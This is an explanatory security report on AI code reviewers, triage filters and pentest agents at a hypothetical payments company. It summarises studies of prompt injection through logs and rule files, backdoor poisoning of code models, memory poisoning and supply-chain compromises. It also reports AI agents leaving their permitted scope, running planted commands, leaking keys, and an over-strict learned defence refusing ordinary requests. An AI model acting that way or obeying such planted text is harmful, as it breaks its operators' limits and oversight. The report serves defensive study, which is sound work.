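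The payments company can compare the agent's activity with a list of the application's pages and functions. For each one, the log should show whether the agent reached it, which account it used and which kinds of attack it tried. The comparison reveals any pages the agent never opened, though it doesn't prove that the agent tested the others well. Coverage can also vary between runs, so one complete log doesn't guarantee that the next run will reach the same pages and functions.

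### Containing the agent

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that cyber tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's service, and the service's key should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check this setup before every evaluation and, under close supervision, ask the model to try to escape. The payments company would also have to let the sandbox connect to the staging server.

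Containers may be too weak to isolate a target that could be hostile. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out that an attacker who finds a flaw in the container software or the underlying operating system might escape. Using a separate virtual machine and deleting it after each run is safer, and also removes anything the target installed.

A network allow-list, which blocks every connection except approved ones, would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company with the matching name. The agent's operator should enforce the list outside the agent's machine and check where each connection goes, since a shortened link can hide its destination. But an allow-list can't protect secrets from the target itself, because it has to permit connections to the target. In the AgentTrap experiment, the agents sent their keys to the application they were testing. The only reliable way to protect valuable credentials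 is to keep them out of the agent's reach.

Disposable accounts limit the data a hostile target can steal and the damage an agent can do by mistake. The company can create two test customers with invented data for each run, delete them afterwards and restore the database from a saved copy. These accounts should have no access to real payments or email. Without these precautions, an agent that tests a "delete invoice" button might delete a real record or send a customer a false notice.

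Fragile applications also need hard limits on the number and speed of requests. When XBOW's validator checks whether an attacker could make a site's cache store an error page and serve it to everyone, it adds a random value to each request so that real visitors don't receive the error. A cap on the time and money the agent spends on any one part of the application could also stop a tarpit from consuming the whole run. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because a model can exceed a limit that is only in its instructions.

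The instructions still matter for setting scope. Anthropic recommends listing the permitted targets and actions, and telling the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. If that claim is false, the model may treat real systems it finds as part of a simulation. Testers should also confirm that the target is running and the task is possible, because agents often look elsewhere when they get stuck.

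A monitor given the permitted scope can stop a run that goes beyond it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Other monitors, which reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. The payments company's monitor should therefore check where the agent connects and what it does there, regardless of the agent's explanation.

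An agent strictly contained on an isolated staging server can't reach the banks and suppliers that the live service depends on, so it won't find flaws in those connections. The company would need to list the connections in the report as untested and arrange separate tests, with each outside organisation's permission and a person supervising.

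## Triage assistants that dismiss real problems

For each alert, the payments company's filter gives the model the scanner's message, the flagged line and some of the surrounding code. The model returns a verdict with a short explanation. More elaborate filters let the model open other files, or use program analysis to work out what must be true before the flagged line can run.

### What a wrong dismissal costs

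If the filter keeps a false alarm, a developer reads the code, sees that nothing is wrong and closes the alert. But nobody looks again at an alert the filter has dismissed, so a real flaw stays in the product while the company's records show the alert as closed.

Dismissing an alert is harder than confirming one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a model can confirm a flaw by finding one way to trigger it, but has to rule out every way to trigger it before dismissing an alert.

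The filter described earlier passed on 135 of the month's 1,000 alerts. Suppose the company switches to a stricter one that removes 95% of the 950 false alarms and keeps 90% of the 50 real ones. Developers then receive an average of 47.5 false alarms and 45 real ones a month, or about 93 alerts. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that checking one alarm takes about 10 minutes at the Chinese technology company Tencent. At that rate, the stricter filter saves about 150 hours a month compared with checking all 1,000 alerts, but it removes the alerts for 5 real flaws.

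Now suppose the filter's recall falls by 19 percentage points, to 71%. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured drops of up to 19 points when they gave models false notes about code. The filter would then dismiss 14 or 15 real flaws a month.

| | Real flaws lost | False alarms kept | Alerts for developers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 950 | 1,000 | 167 hours |
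| Filter with 90% recall | 5 | 47.5 | 92.5 | 15 hours |
| Same filter with 71% recall | 14.5 | 47.5 | 83 | 14 hours |

Developers would have trouble noticing the change. Their list gets about ten alerts shorter, which could easily pass for a quiet month.

False alarms do more harm when an agent repairs whatever the scanner reports. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models had instructions to put the task first, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed an analyser's alerts and removed a network setting that the program needed. A server without that setting may work on the developer's machine and fail only after release. A company that uses such an agent has more reason to filter alerts strictly, but it could also have a person approve the repairs.

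### How many real flaws the filters lose

Du and colleagues tested filters on 433 alarms from Tencent's own scanner, of which 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. The alarms covered three common errors: using a null pointer, reading or writing outside an array, and dividing by zero. Simply asking a model for a verdict removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs.

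Two hybrid methods did much better. LLM4SA gives the model the scanner's report and hundreds of lines of related code. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the path to the suspected error, and an agent then gathers the code needed to judge whether the program can follow that path.

| Model | False alarms removed by LLM4SA | Real bugs lost by LLM4SA | False alarms removed by LLM4PFA | Real bugs lost by LLM4PFA |
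|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 17 of 105 | 98% | 26 of 105 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89% | 29 of 105 | 94% | 13 of 105 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 96% | 37 of 105 | 98% | 22 of 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 15 of 105 | 95% | 15 of 105 |

LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Its recall was always below the 90% that Du and colleagues say companies expect. The mistakes were concentrated in complicated code. Where every method failed, the function containing the alarm had on average 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than usual.

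Tencent already has two people check any alarm that the first reviewer considers false. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one of those reviews, at a cost of at most $0.12 per alarm. They also report that a model's explanation shortens a person's check from about 10 minutes to 3. If the payments company used the model only to explain alerts, a person could review all 1,000 in about 50 hours. That would take far longer than reading 93 alerts, but no alert would be dismissed without a person seeing it. The person might still accept a wrong explanation.

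*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared a single prompt with three agent programs: Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent. One test used 50 alerts from real Java projects, 31 of them false and 19 real. The table shows how many of each the filters dismissed. The totals vary because some combinations did not return a result for every alert.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5 |
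|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 19 of 31 false, 5 of 19 real | 21 of 31 false, 11 of 19 real | 24 of 28 false, 8 of 14 real |
| Aider | 23 of 30 false, 4 of 19 real | 17 of 31 false, 2 of 19 real | 25 of 27 false, 8 of 14 real |
| OpenHands | 21 of 31 false, 2 of 19 real | 12 of 31 false, 0 of 19 real | 28 of 30 false, 12 of 18 real |
| SWE-agent | 18 of 28 false, 5 of 19 real | 15 of 29 false, 2 of 19 real | 25 of 28 false, 9 of 19 real |

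GPT-5 in OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the best result and the one highlighted in the paper's abstract, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands was the only combination that dismissed no real flaws, and it removed fewer than half of the false alarms. The sample is small and one person assigned most of the labels, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Buyers still cannot judge a filter's safety by its removal rate unless the supplier also reports how many real flaws the filter dismissed.

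A larger test used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs with known flaws. Four conventional scanners together had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced that to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the vulnerable programs it assessed (314 of 1,411).

Those losses varied widely by type of flaw. The agent missed 1.1% of the flaws that let an attacker alter a database command and 2.4% of those that let one run system commands. It missed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, a related technique that protects stored passwords. The agent can check for the first two types by tracing a customer's text through the code. Judging an encryption method requires knowledge of which methods are too weak and what the program protects, and the agent sometimes dismissed a warning about a real weakness as mere advice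 on good practice.

Based on this pattern, the payments company could let the filter dismiss alerts about database commands and send every encryption alert to a person. It would first need to check that the pattern holds for its own code, because the benchmark's programs are artificial and the models date from 2025.

Xiong and Zhang's most encouraging result came from 50 alerts in five C and C++ projects. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only 1 of 28 real alerts. Developers had fixed the projects' vulnerabilities after the model's training ended. In at least 12 of the false alarms, the scanner had wrongly reported a variable as unused, which an agent can check by searching for a later use. Without the ability to search, a model given the same files in a single prompt identified only 8 of the 22 false alarms.

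*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes the decisions of models used after a scanner as highly sensitive to prompt wording and to how the system divides the input. It is therefore risky to assume that a result from one filter applies to another.

Checking a small random sample of the dismissed alerts gives only weak protection. With 90% recall, the company's filter dismisses about 908 alerts, 5 of them real, and a random check of 50 has only a 24% chance of including a real flaw. With 71% recall the chance rises to about 55%, so the company could still miss the deterioration. It would do better to check more alerts of the types the filter handles poorly. Xiong and Zhang advise against ever letting an agent suppress alerts automatically, and their figures strongly support this for encryption flaws.

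### Assurances that models accept without checking

A scanner can wrongly report that a safety check is missing or that one exists. Liu and Gao tested whether models treat these two errors differently.

The researchers used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. Their own analyser wrote notes about the risky operations in each function, including which checks protected them. The researchers then changed the notes without changing the code, adding either a false assurance that a vulnerable function contained a check it lacked or a false alarm that a repaired function lacked adequate protection. In all, they ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four companies.

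The model deepseek-chat identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions with false alarms and 67% with true notes.

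Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because a model that calls almost every function vulnerable has little room to move further in that direction. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes
- Alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes
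- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero would mean the model follows both kinds equally. Across the seven further models, the average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao chose this test before running those models, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern found afterwards.

The models' answers suggest that this happens because an alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look for the check, which it often finds, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect both kinds of error when asked.

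This seems to conflict with Shahriar and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged many more safe functions when told that an automated analysis had marked them vulnerable. But a bare label gives a model nothing specific to check, while Liu and Gao's notes pointed to particular operations.

An ordinary alert filter mostly judges alarms, which the models in this study handled well. The danger grows when the scanner also passes on guarantees, such as that a particular function cleans customers' text. Such a guarantee may be out of date, or an attacker may have found a way to trigger it. The payments company's loss of 14 or 15 flaws is close to a worst case because it would require a false assurance to accompany every real alert.

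#### Instructions and separate checks

The researchers first tried to solve the problem by rewording the notes. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. This was the best of four methods they tried on the same 83 functions, so they repeated the test on 66 new ones. The rate on the new functions rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that chance could explain. A company that tries several prompts on a small set of examples and keeps the winner can easily overestimate how well that prompt works.

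They then moved the checking into a separate model call. The first call compares each claim with the code, and the second reviews the function, given a list of the claims the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, with the analysis fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true.

For a second model, qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, and its detection rate with true notes fell by 5 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Separate checking is therefore promising but unproven as a general remedy, and it doubles the number of model calls. Withholding the contradicted claims helped less than showing them as contradicted.

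The study covered single C and C++ functions, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. True notes raised overall accuracy by only about 2 points. Leaving out a scanner's guarantees when the model doesn't need them may still hurt detection. When the researchers removed all the assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by 10 points on the vulnerable functions for which it had true, relevant notes.

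### Leaving the decision to program analysis

Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, which relies on a conventional analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rather than the model to decide whether to dismiss an alert. The model writes a small test program, called a harness, that sets up the part of the software the alert concerns. Frama-C/Eva then works out every value that the variables in the harness could take, and EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if this analysis rules out the reported error.

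This is practical because analysing a small part of a program precisely is much easier than analysing all of it. But the analyser examines the harness, so a mistake in the harness can hide a real bug. In one of the researchers' examples, an Android audio driver can write past the end of a list that has room for 16 items. A quick reading suggests that the code is safe because it rejects any requested number above 16. However, the check accepts negative numbers, and the program then copies the number into a smaller variable that keeps only the last 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) therefore passes the check and becomes 17, which is more than the list can hold.

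A model might limit the number to between 0 and 16 in the harness, which is a reasonable assumption. The analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the driver would still have the bug. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

EVIDENT tries to prevent such mistakes with three checks:

- Every relevant input must keep the full range of values that its type allows.
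- The analysis must reach the line where the scanner reported the error.
- The harness must not skip an intermediate step on the reported path and still reach a later one.

If a check fails, the model gets a chance to repair the harness. If it can't, EVIDENT keeps the alert for a person.

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alerts from Android drivers, of which 160 were false and 40 were confirmed bugs. With each of four models, it removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms and lost none of the bugs. The next table compares it with methods in which GPT-5.5 made the final decision.

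| Method, with GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs lost, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex with instructions to avoid losing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an earlier filter | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a security filter because it counts keeping a false alarm and dismissing a real bug as equally bad. This equal weighting is why EVIDENT had the lowest accuracy of the four, at 71%.

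The researchers also changed parts of the design to see which mattered. When they let GPT-5.5 choose the input values and nothing checked the harness, the system lost 9 bugs. When they kept the finished harnesses and the analyser's results but let GPT-5.5 make the final decision, the system lost 4 bugs and removed slightly fewer false alarms. In three of those four cases, the model had misunderstood how C handles integers.

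#### What forty bugs can show

The true loss rate could be above zero even though none of the 40 bugs was lost. The earlier formula for attacks that always failed gives an upper limit of 3.84 / (40 + 3.84), or about 9%. Using four models doesn't lower that limit much, because all four were tested on the same 40 bugs.

The bugs were also similar. One scanner had found 39 of them, all in sound drivers and one other group of drivers. EVIDENT's three checks were developed on the same 200 alerts, with harnesses from a different model, so some of their success may come from being fitted to these cases. Even so, the other methods lost 4 to 18 of the same bugs, which is strong evidence that EVIDENT's design is safer for this kind of code.

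That safety would take up developers' time at the payments company. If EVIDENT removed false alarms at its best measured rate, developers would still receive about 394 alerts a month and spend about 66 hours on them. Each alert would also cost about $0.50 and take about 10 minutes of computing time, though the company could process many at once.

EVIDENT works on errors that an analyser can define precisely, such as writing outside an array. It has no rule for which customer may read which invoice. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to build an accurate harness, so they didn't test whether a misleading comment in the code could steer it.

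### Attackers who write in the logs

Triage assistants also read security logs, which record events such as visits and failed logins. Suppose the payments company uses one to decide which events an engineer should see. The website's server records the address each visitor requests, the name their browser gives, and the username they enter when they try to log in. The visitor supplies all of this text, so an attacker can include instructions for the assistant in the same request that attacks the site.

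In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text planted in logs could mislead GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. They wrote artificial logs and added four kinds of text to the malicious entries: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and orders disguised as encoded data. They asked the model to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack on the summary counted as successful if the model left out the intrusion, played it down or followed the planted instruction.

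All three defences marked log fields as untrusted data. One also removed suspicious phrases, and another limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows the success rate of the best attack in each case, and the last column gives the average across all four kinds of attack and all three tasks.

| Defence | Labelling | Summary | Recommended response | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
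| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 27% |
| Mark fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17% |
| Mark fields and remove suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Mark fields and limit the answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 12% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work because they include two kinds of attack, out of four, that rarely or never worked. Direct orders never changed a label, and disguised orders failed everywhere. A real attacker would use the attacks that worked, which were a false claim of authority for labels and an imitation of the log's structure for summaries. Against those attacks, limiting the answers was no better overall than removing suspicious phrases, even though it had the lowest average.

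Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model chooses what to mention. In the undefended test where 96% of attacks succeeded, no summary explicitly called the event harmless, so a monitor that checked only for that label would have missed every successful attack. The failure of the disguised orders is also a rough control and suggests that the model seldom overlooked an intrusion unless the planted text misled it.

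#### Assistants that can act on what they read

Some assistants can also repair the problems they find in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models access to cloud logs and tools for running commands. Shah planted 32 commands in the logs, many presented as official repair steps, and ran each test five times. The test system intercepted the commands before they could do damage.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to investigate | Tried a dangerous command on harmless logs |
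|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model to investigate without making repairs was very effective for every model except Llama. However, the instruction would not stop a misleading summary, and it also prevents the automatic repairs a company may have bought the assistant to make. If the company doesn't want repairs, removing the repair tools is more reliable than an instruction.

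The last column shows that some models are dangerous even without an attacker. Llama often treated commands in ordinary logs as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, but it tried other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack tests and in none of the tests with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it even though it often recognised the attack. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest.

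Commercial filters for prompt injection gave almost no protection. Microsoft's filter detected 1 of the 32 texts planted in the logs and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts outside them. The timestamps and error messages around a planted command apparently made it look like normal maintenance.

Shah recommends giving the assistant as few powers as possible and having ordinary software check each command. The software could allow commands that only read data, ask a person to approve changes, and block commands that alter access rights or run arbitrary programs.

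These controls don't prevent a wrong dismissal, because dismissing an alert requires no command. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the log fields that support any verdict that an event is harmless, and having a person review a summary before it stops an alert from reaching an engineer. The payments company could also let the assistant raise but never lower the severity that conventional monitoring assigns to an event. An attacker could then still cause false alarms, but couldn't use the log to suppress a serious alert.

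## Poisoned training data, memory and tool software

Poisoning persists, so it affects even checks of code the attacker never touched. By contrast, a misleading description, a disguised flaw or a planted log entry affects only the checks that read it. If the dishonest contractor's pull request fools the payments company's AI reviewer, the reviewer can still catch the next person's mistake.

Suppose the contractor gets the company's alert filter to store the claim that an internal library cleans all customer text, and then leaves. Six months later, an honest developer uses the library in a way that lets raw text through. The scanner raises an alert and the filter dismisses it. Nothing in the developer's code is deceptive, so examining that code would not explain the missed flaw.

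| Route | Who can write to it | How long the corruption lasts | How the company could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose code or labels end up in the training set | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | With difficulty, because the model behaves normally on most code |
| Memory, feedback and retrieved examples | Usually people who can change the repository or dismiss alerts | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | By reading the stored entries and the dismissals that relied on them |
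| Merged instruction files | Anyone whose change a maintainer merges | Until someone edits the file | From the file's history and a scan for invisible characters |
| The tool's own software | The supplier, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems | Until the company installs a clean version and replaces exposed credentials | By comparing the installed files with a known good version |

### Backdoors in training data

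A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from tampered training examples. The attacker takes vulnerable functions, adds a trigger (the same kind of unusual but harmless feature) to each, and labels them safe. A model trained on these examples learns to treat the trigger as a sign of safe code, so the attacker can later hide a real flaw by adding the trigger to the function that contains it.

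CodeBreaker, a well-known 2024 attack, targeted code completion and disguised the insecure code it planted so that scanners would not flag it. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked a vulnerability detector instead. They trained CodeBERT, a small code model, on 21,854 C and C++ functions and poisoned between 0.1% and 0.5% of them. The table shows how many vulnerable functions the detector still caught when they contained the backdoor's trigger.

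| Trigger | Caught, no poisoning | Caught, 21 poisoned examples | Caught, 109 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition that is never true | 43.3% | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| A particular function name | 36.6% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| A number written as an equivalent sum or other expression | 41.9% | 38.7% | 12.8% |

To choose the poisoned examples, the researchers measured how much a test model's confidence in "safe" changed when they masked the trigger in each candidate, and kept the candidates with the largest change. This selection matters most when the attacker can plant very few examples. With 21 examples, the never-true condition hid 14.0 percentage points more flaws than it did without poisoning when the examples were selected this way, but only 3.9 points more when they were chosen at random.

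Accuracy on ordinary code stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 63.1%, so a standard test would not reveal the backdoor. But even the clean model would make a poor security gate, because its accuracy is low and it misses more than half of these flaws. The study shows that the mechanism works on a small, weak model, but it provides little evidence about the much larger models in commercial reviewers.

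A trigger doesn't have to look odd. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) used rare coding styles as triggers, such as starting variable names with an underscore. Their attack succeeded 93% of the time against CodeBERT with 5% of the training data poisoned, and 96% against a 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder with 10% poisoned. It needs far more poisoned examples than the attack by Lee and colleagues, but the examples are harder to find. In the StarCoder test, four automated defences detected an average of 21% of them, compared with 54% to 62% for triggers that insert odd names or dead code.

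Those defences also flagged about 10% of the clean examples. In a set of 20,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned, they would on average flag about 420 poisoned examples and 1,760 clean ones, leaving almost 1,600 poisoned examples in place.

Rewriting all the training code in one style can remove a trigger, but only if the rewriting rule covers the coding habit used as the trigger. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a rule that replaced the trigger style with a similar one cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 7%. A rule about an unrelated habit left it at 89%, and a rule that imposed the trigger style raised it to 99%.

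A company that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored language models for testing whether an auditor can recover the trigger without that data. Simple searches over tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads, found triggers that more elaborate methods missed. The models contain four kinds of planted behaviour, none of which concerns vulnerability detection. A search for suspicious tokens also may not help when the trigger is a coding style.

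#### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. If attackers instead had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest models would be almost impossible to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

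This removes one reason to think large models are safe. However, the researchers did not test vulnerability detectors, so their result does not show how many poisoned documents it would take to make an AI code reviewer label a flaw as safe.

The payments company may face a more immediate risk if it fine-tunes a filter on its own triage decisions. A year's alerts would give it 12,000 examples, and one person with permission to close alerts could mislabel 60 of them, or 0.5%.

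### Memory, feedback and retrieved examples

Many tools learn from their users without retraining. They store project notes or retrieve similar past cases, and add them to the model's prompt. A false entry can therefore influence every later check that retrieves it.

Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026) analyses thousands of such notes in the company's scanning product. About 26% are claims that certain code never runs in production, and 22% are claims that a framework already provides some protection. Most are presumably true and save developers a lot of work, but Liu and Gao found that models tend to accept such assurances without checking them.

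When a developer dismisses a finding and explains why, Semgrep can turn the explanation into a suggested memory. If an administrator approves it, the memory applies to all future scans. In an example from Semgrep's *Imagine zero false positive SAST*, one memory marked 580 of more than 3,000 findings as false positives at once. GitHub describes a triage agent that directly reads the reasons people gave for dismissing past alerts when it judges similar ones.

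The contractor could exploit either design by dismissing the alert about the search page with a plausible but false reason. The tool might then dismiss the same kind of flaw in other people's code. This scenario is inferred from how the products work and is not a reported attack. The measured attacks were on related kinds of system.

- **Stored instructions:** *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) hid instructions in outside material that general-purpose agents read, so that the agents would save them to memory. The average injection success rate was 73.7% for the agent OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code. The aim was to leak private data in later sessions.
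- **User ratings:** *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used feedback on a model's answers to teach it to prefer code that skips a certificate check, which confirms that a program is talking to the right server. The model then wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. This attack changed the code a model writes, not its judgement of other people's code.

A third experiment caused a security defence to block legitimate requests. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested SED, which studies attacks on an AI assistant and writes rules to stop similar ones. They planted an instruction that made the assistant add an outsider to a private chat channel. SED correctly recognised the attack but often wrote a rule so broad that the assistant also refused ordinary requests to add people. The assistant's success rate on such requests fell from 50 out of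 50 to 18 out of 50. In a second batch, the rate was 52%.

The defence still blocked the original attack in all 60 attempts, and five other attacks, meant to corrupt its judgement or rules, failed. Noor and Jiang cite a similar pattern in an earlier study of a defence called Membrane. Poisoning a fifth of its memory raised the rate of successful attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. On this evidence, it is easier to make a learning defence too strict than to make it overlook attacks. That may not hold for a triage tool, which is designed to learn what to ignore.

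Copilot's memory has more protection than a plain list of notes. According to GitHub's documentation, only the activity of people with write access can create facts about a repository, and each fact cites supporting code. Copilot checks the citation before using the fact. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) reports that agents consistently caught and corrected planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The contractor has write access and could cite a real function whose name and comments falsely suggest that it cleans text. GitHub does not report testing this harder case.

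### Rules already merged into the project

Once a maintainer merges an instruction file, its instructions apply from then on to everyone who uses a tool that loads it. Blocking configuration files from untrusted contributions no longer helps, because the file now comes from the main copy.

Reviewers can miss instructions hidden in a file. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) described the Rules File Backdoor, which uses invisible characters to hide instructions in shared rule files. Researchers at the security company Pillar asked Copilot and the code editor Cursor to write a web page. Both added a script from an outside address, as the hidden text instructed, and neither mentioned the script in its reply, SC Media reports. Cursor responded that this was not a vulnerability in its platform.

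*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) later found much weaker effects from visible rules. Three agent setups each attempted 36 coding tasks, once with and once without instruction files that presented safety checks as bad engineering practice. The effect of the files on the share of secure results ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 6. With only one attempt per task in each condition, chance could explain any change smaller than six tasks, or about 17 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

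Both studies measured the code that agents write. The closest evidence on reviews comes from Isbarov and colleagues, who used an unmerged file to make Claude leave a flaw to "another team". A merged file would reach the model the same way. It may be easier to get a model to omit a review comment than to write unsafe code, since the omission looks like a sensible division of work.

The agents' reports are an unreliable way to find a bad rule. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages, while the other two setups rarely did. In 18 sessions an agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in its final message in only four of them. The project's version history is more dependable because it shows who changed the file and when.

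### Compromised suppliers and releases

An attacker who controls the tool's software doesn't need to fool the model. Review services are attractive targets because they hold keys to many customers' code.

*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security used a pull request to run their own code on CodeRabbit's production servers. They obtained the company's secrets and gained read and write access to a million repositories, some of them private. CodeRabbit says in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* that it fixed the flaw before anyone could exploit it maliciously.

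Like CodeRabbit, the review company Qodo was vulnerable to attack. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) reports that the researcher ran code on a Qodo production server and obtained a key with administrator rights over the company's cloud account. An attacker could have used the server to gain write access to customers' repositories.

Criminals did reach customers through Trivy, a conventional open-source vulnerability scanner that many pipelines run automatically. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the supplier's account. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful access token through a badly configured pipeline. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and alter two ready-made pipeline steps that install and run it.

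Most users didn't have to install anything new to be affected. A pipeline often refers to a step by a version tag, a label that the step's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main step, so pipelines that had used the same version for years ran the attackers' code. That code stole credentials before running the real scan, so the job looked normal.

The malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours and the altered main step for about twelve, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). Three days later, the attackers published more malicious versions. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected.

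The attackers wanted credentials, and Aqua does not report that they falsified any scan results. They could also have used their control to remove chosen findings from the output. An AI reviewer installed as a pipeline step would be exposed in the same way.

### Comparing the defences

**Provenance records** show where a component came from and who changed it. They work best when the company controls the material. If the payments company records who closed each alert, it can remove one person's labels before training a filter. Names and dates alone are weak evidence because they can be copied, as the Trivy attackers did from the original changes. The attackers could not copy GitHub's cryptographic signatures, so their versions were unsigned. A company that required signatures could have rejected those versions.

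**Pinned versions** protect against moved tags. Aqua recommends identifying each pipeline step by its full commit hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code does. But the pin covers only the step itself. According to advice published by Docker, some older pinned copies of the main Trivy step were safe but could still fetch a second step that was compromised. Pinning also delays fixes to the tool, and it doesn't protect users of a hosted service such as CodeRabbit, because the supplier decides what runs on its servers.

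**Reviewing memory changes** stops a bad entry before it spreads. Timing matters because the defence tested in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* greatly reduced the number of planted instructions that agents saved but gave little protection against those already in memory. Semgrep lets administrators preview how many findings a suggested memory would remove, but they can't tell from the number whether any of those findings are real.

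Noor and Jiang tried a more informative check. Before SED saved a rule, their system looked for missing limits in the rule and tested it on eight legitimate requests. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, the system narrowed 9, and 1 stayed too broad. The payments company could instead test each proposed "ignore" rule on known vulnerabilities and reject any rule that hides one.

A person should make the final decision on whether to accept a coding agent's changes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite themselves to score better on a benchmark, which the researchers had poisoned to reward turning off certificate checks. The researchers added an AI security reviewer with instructions to veto unsafe changes, but it accepted the change that turned off the checks, reasoning that the change applied only to testing.

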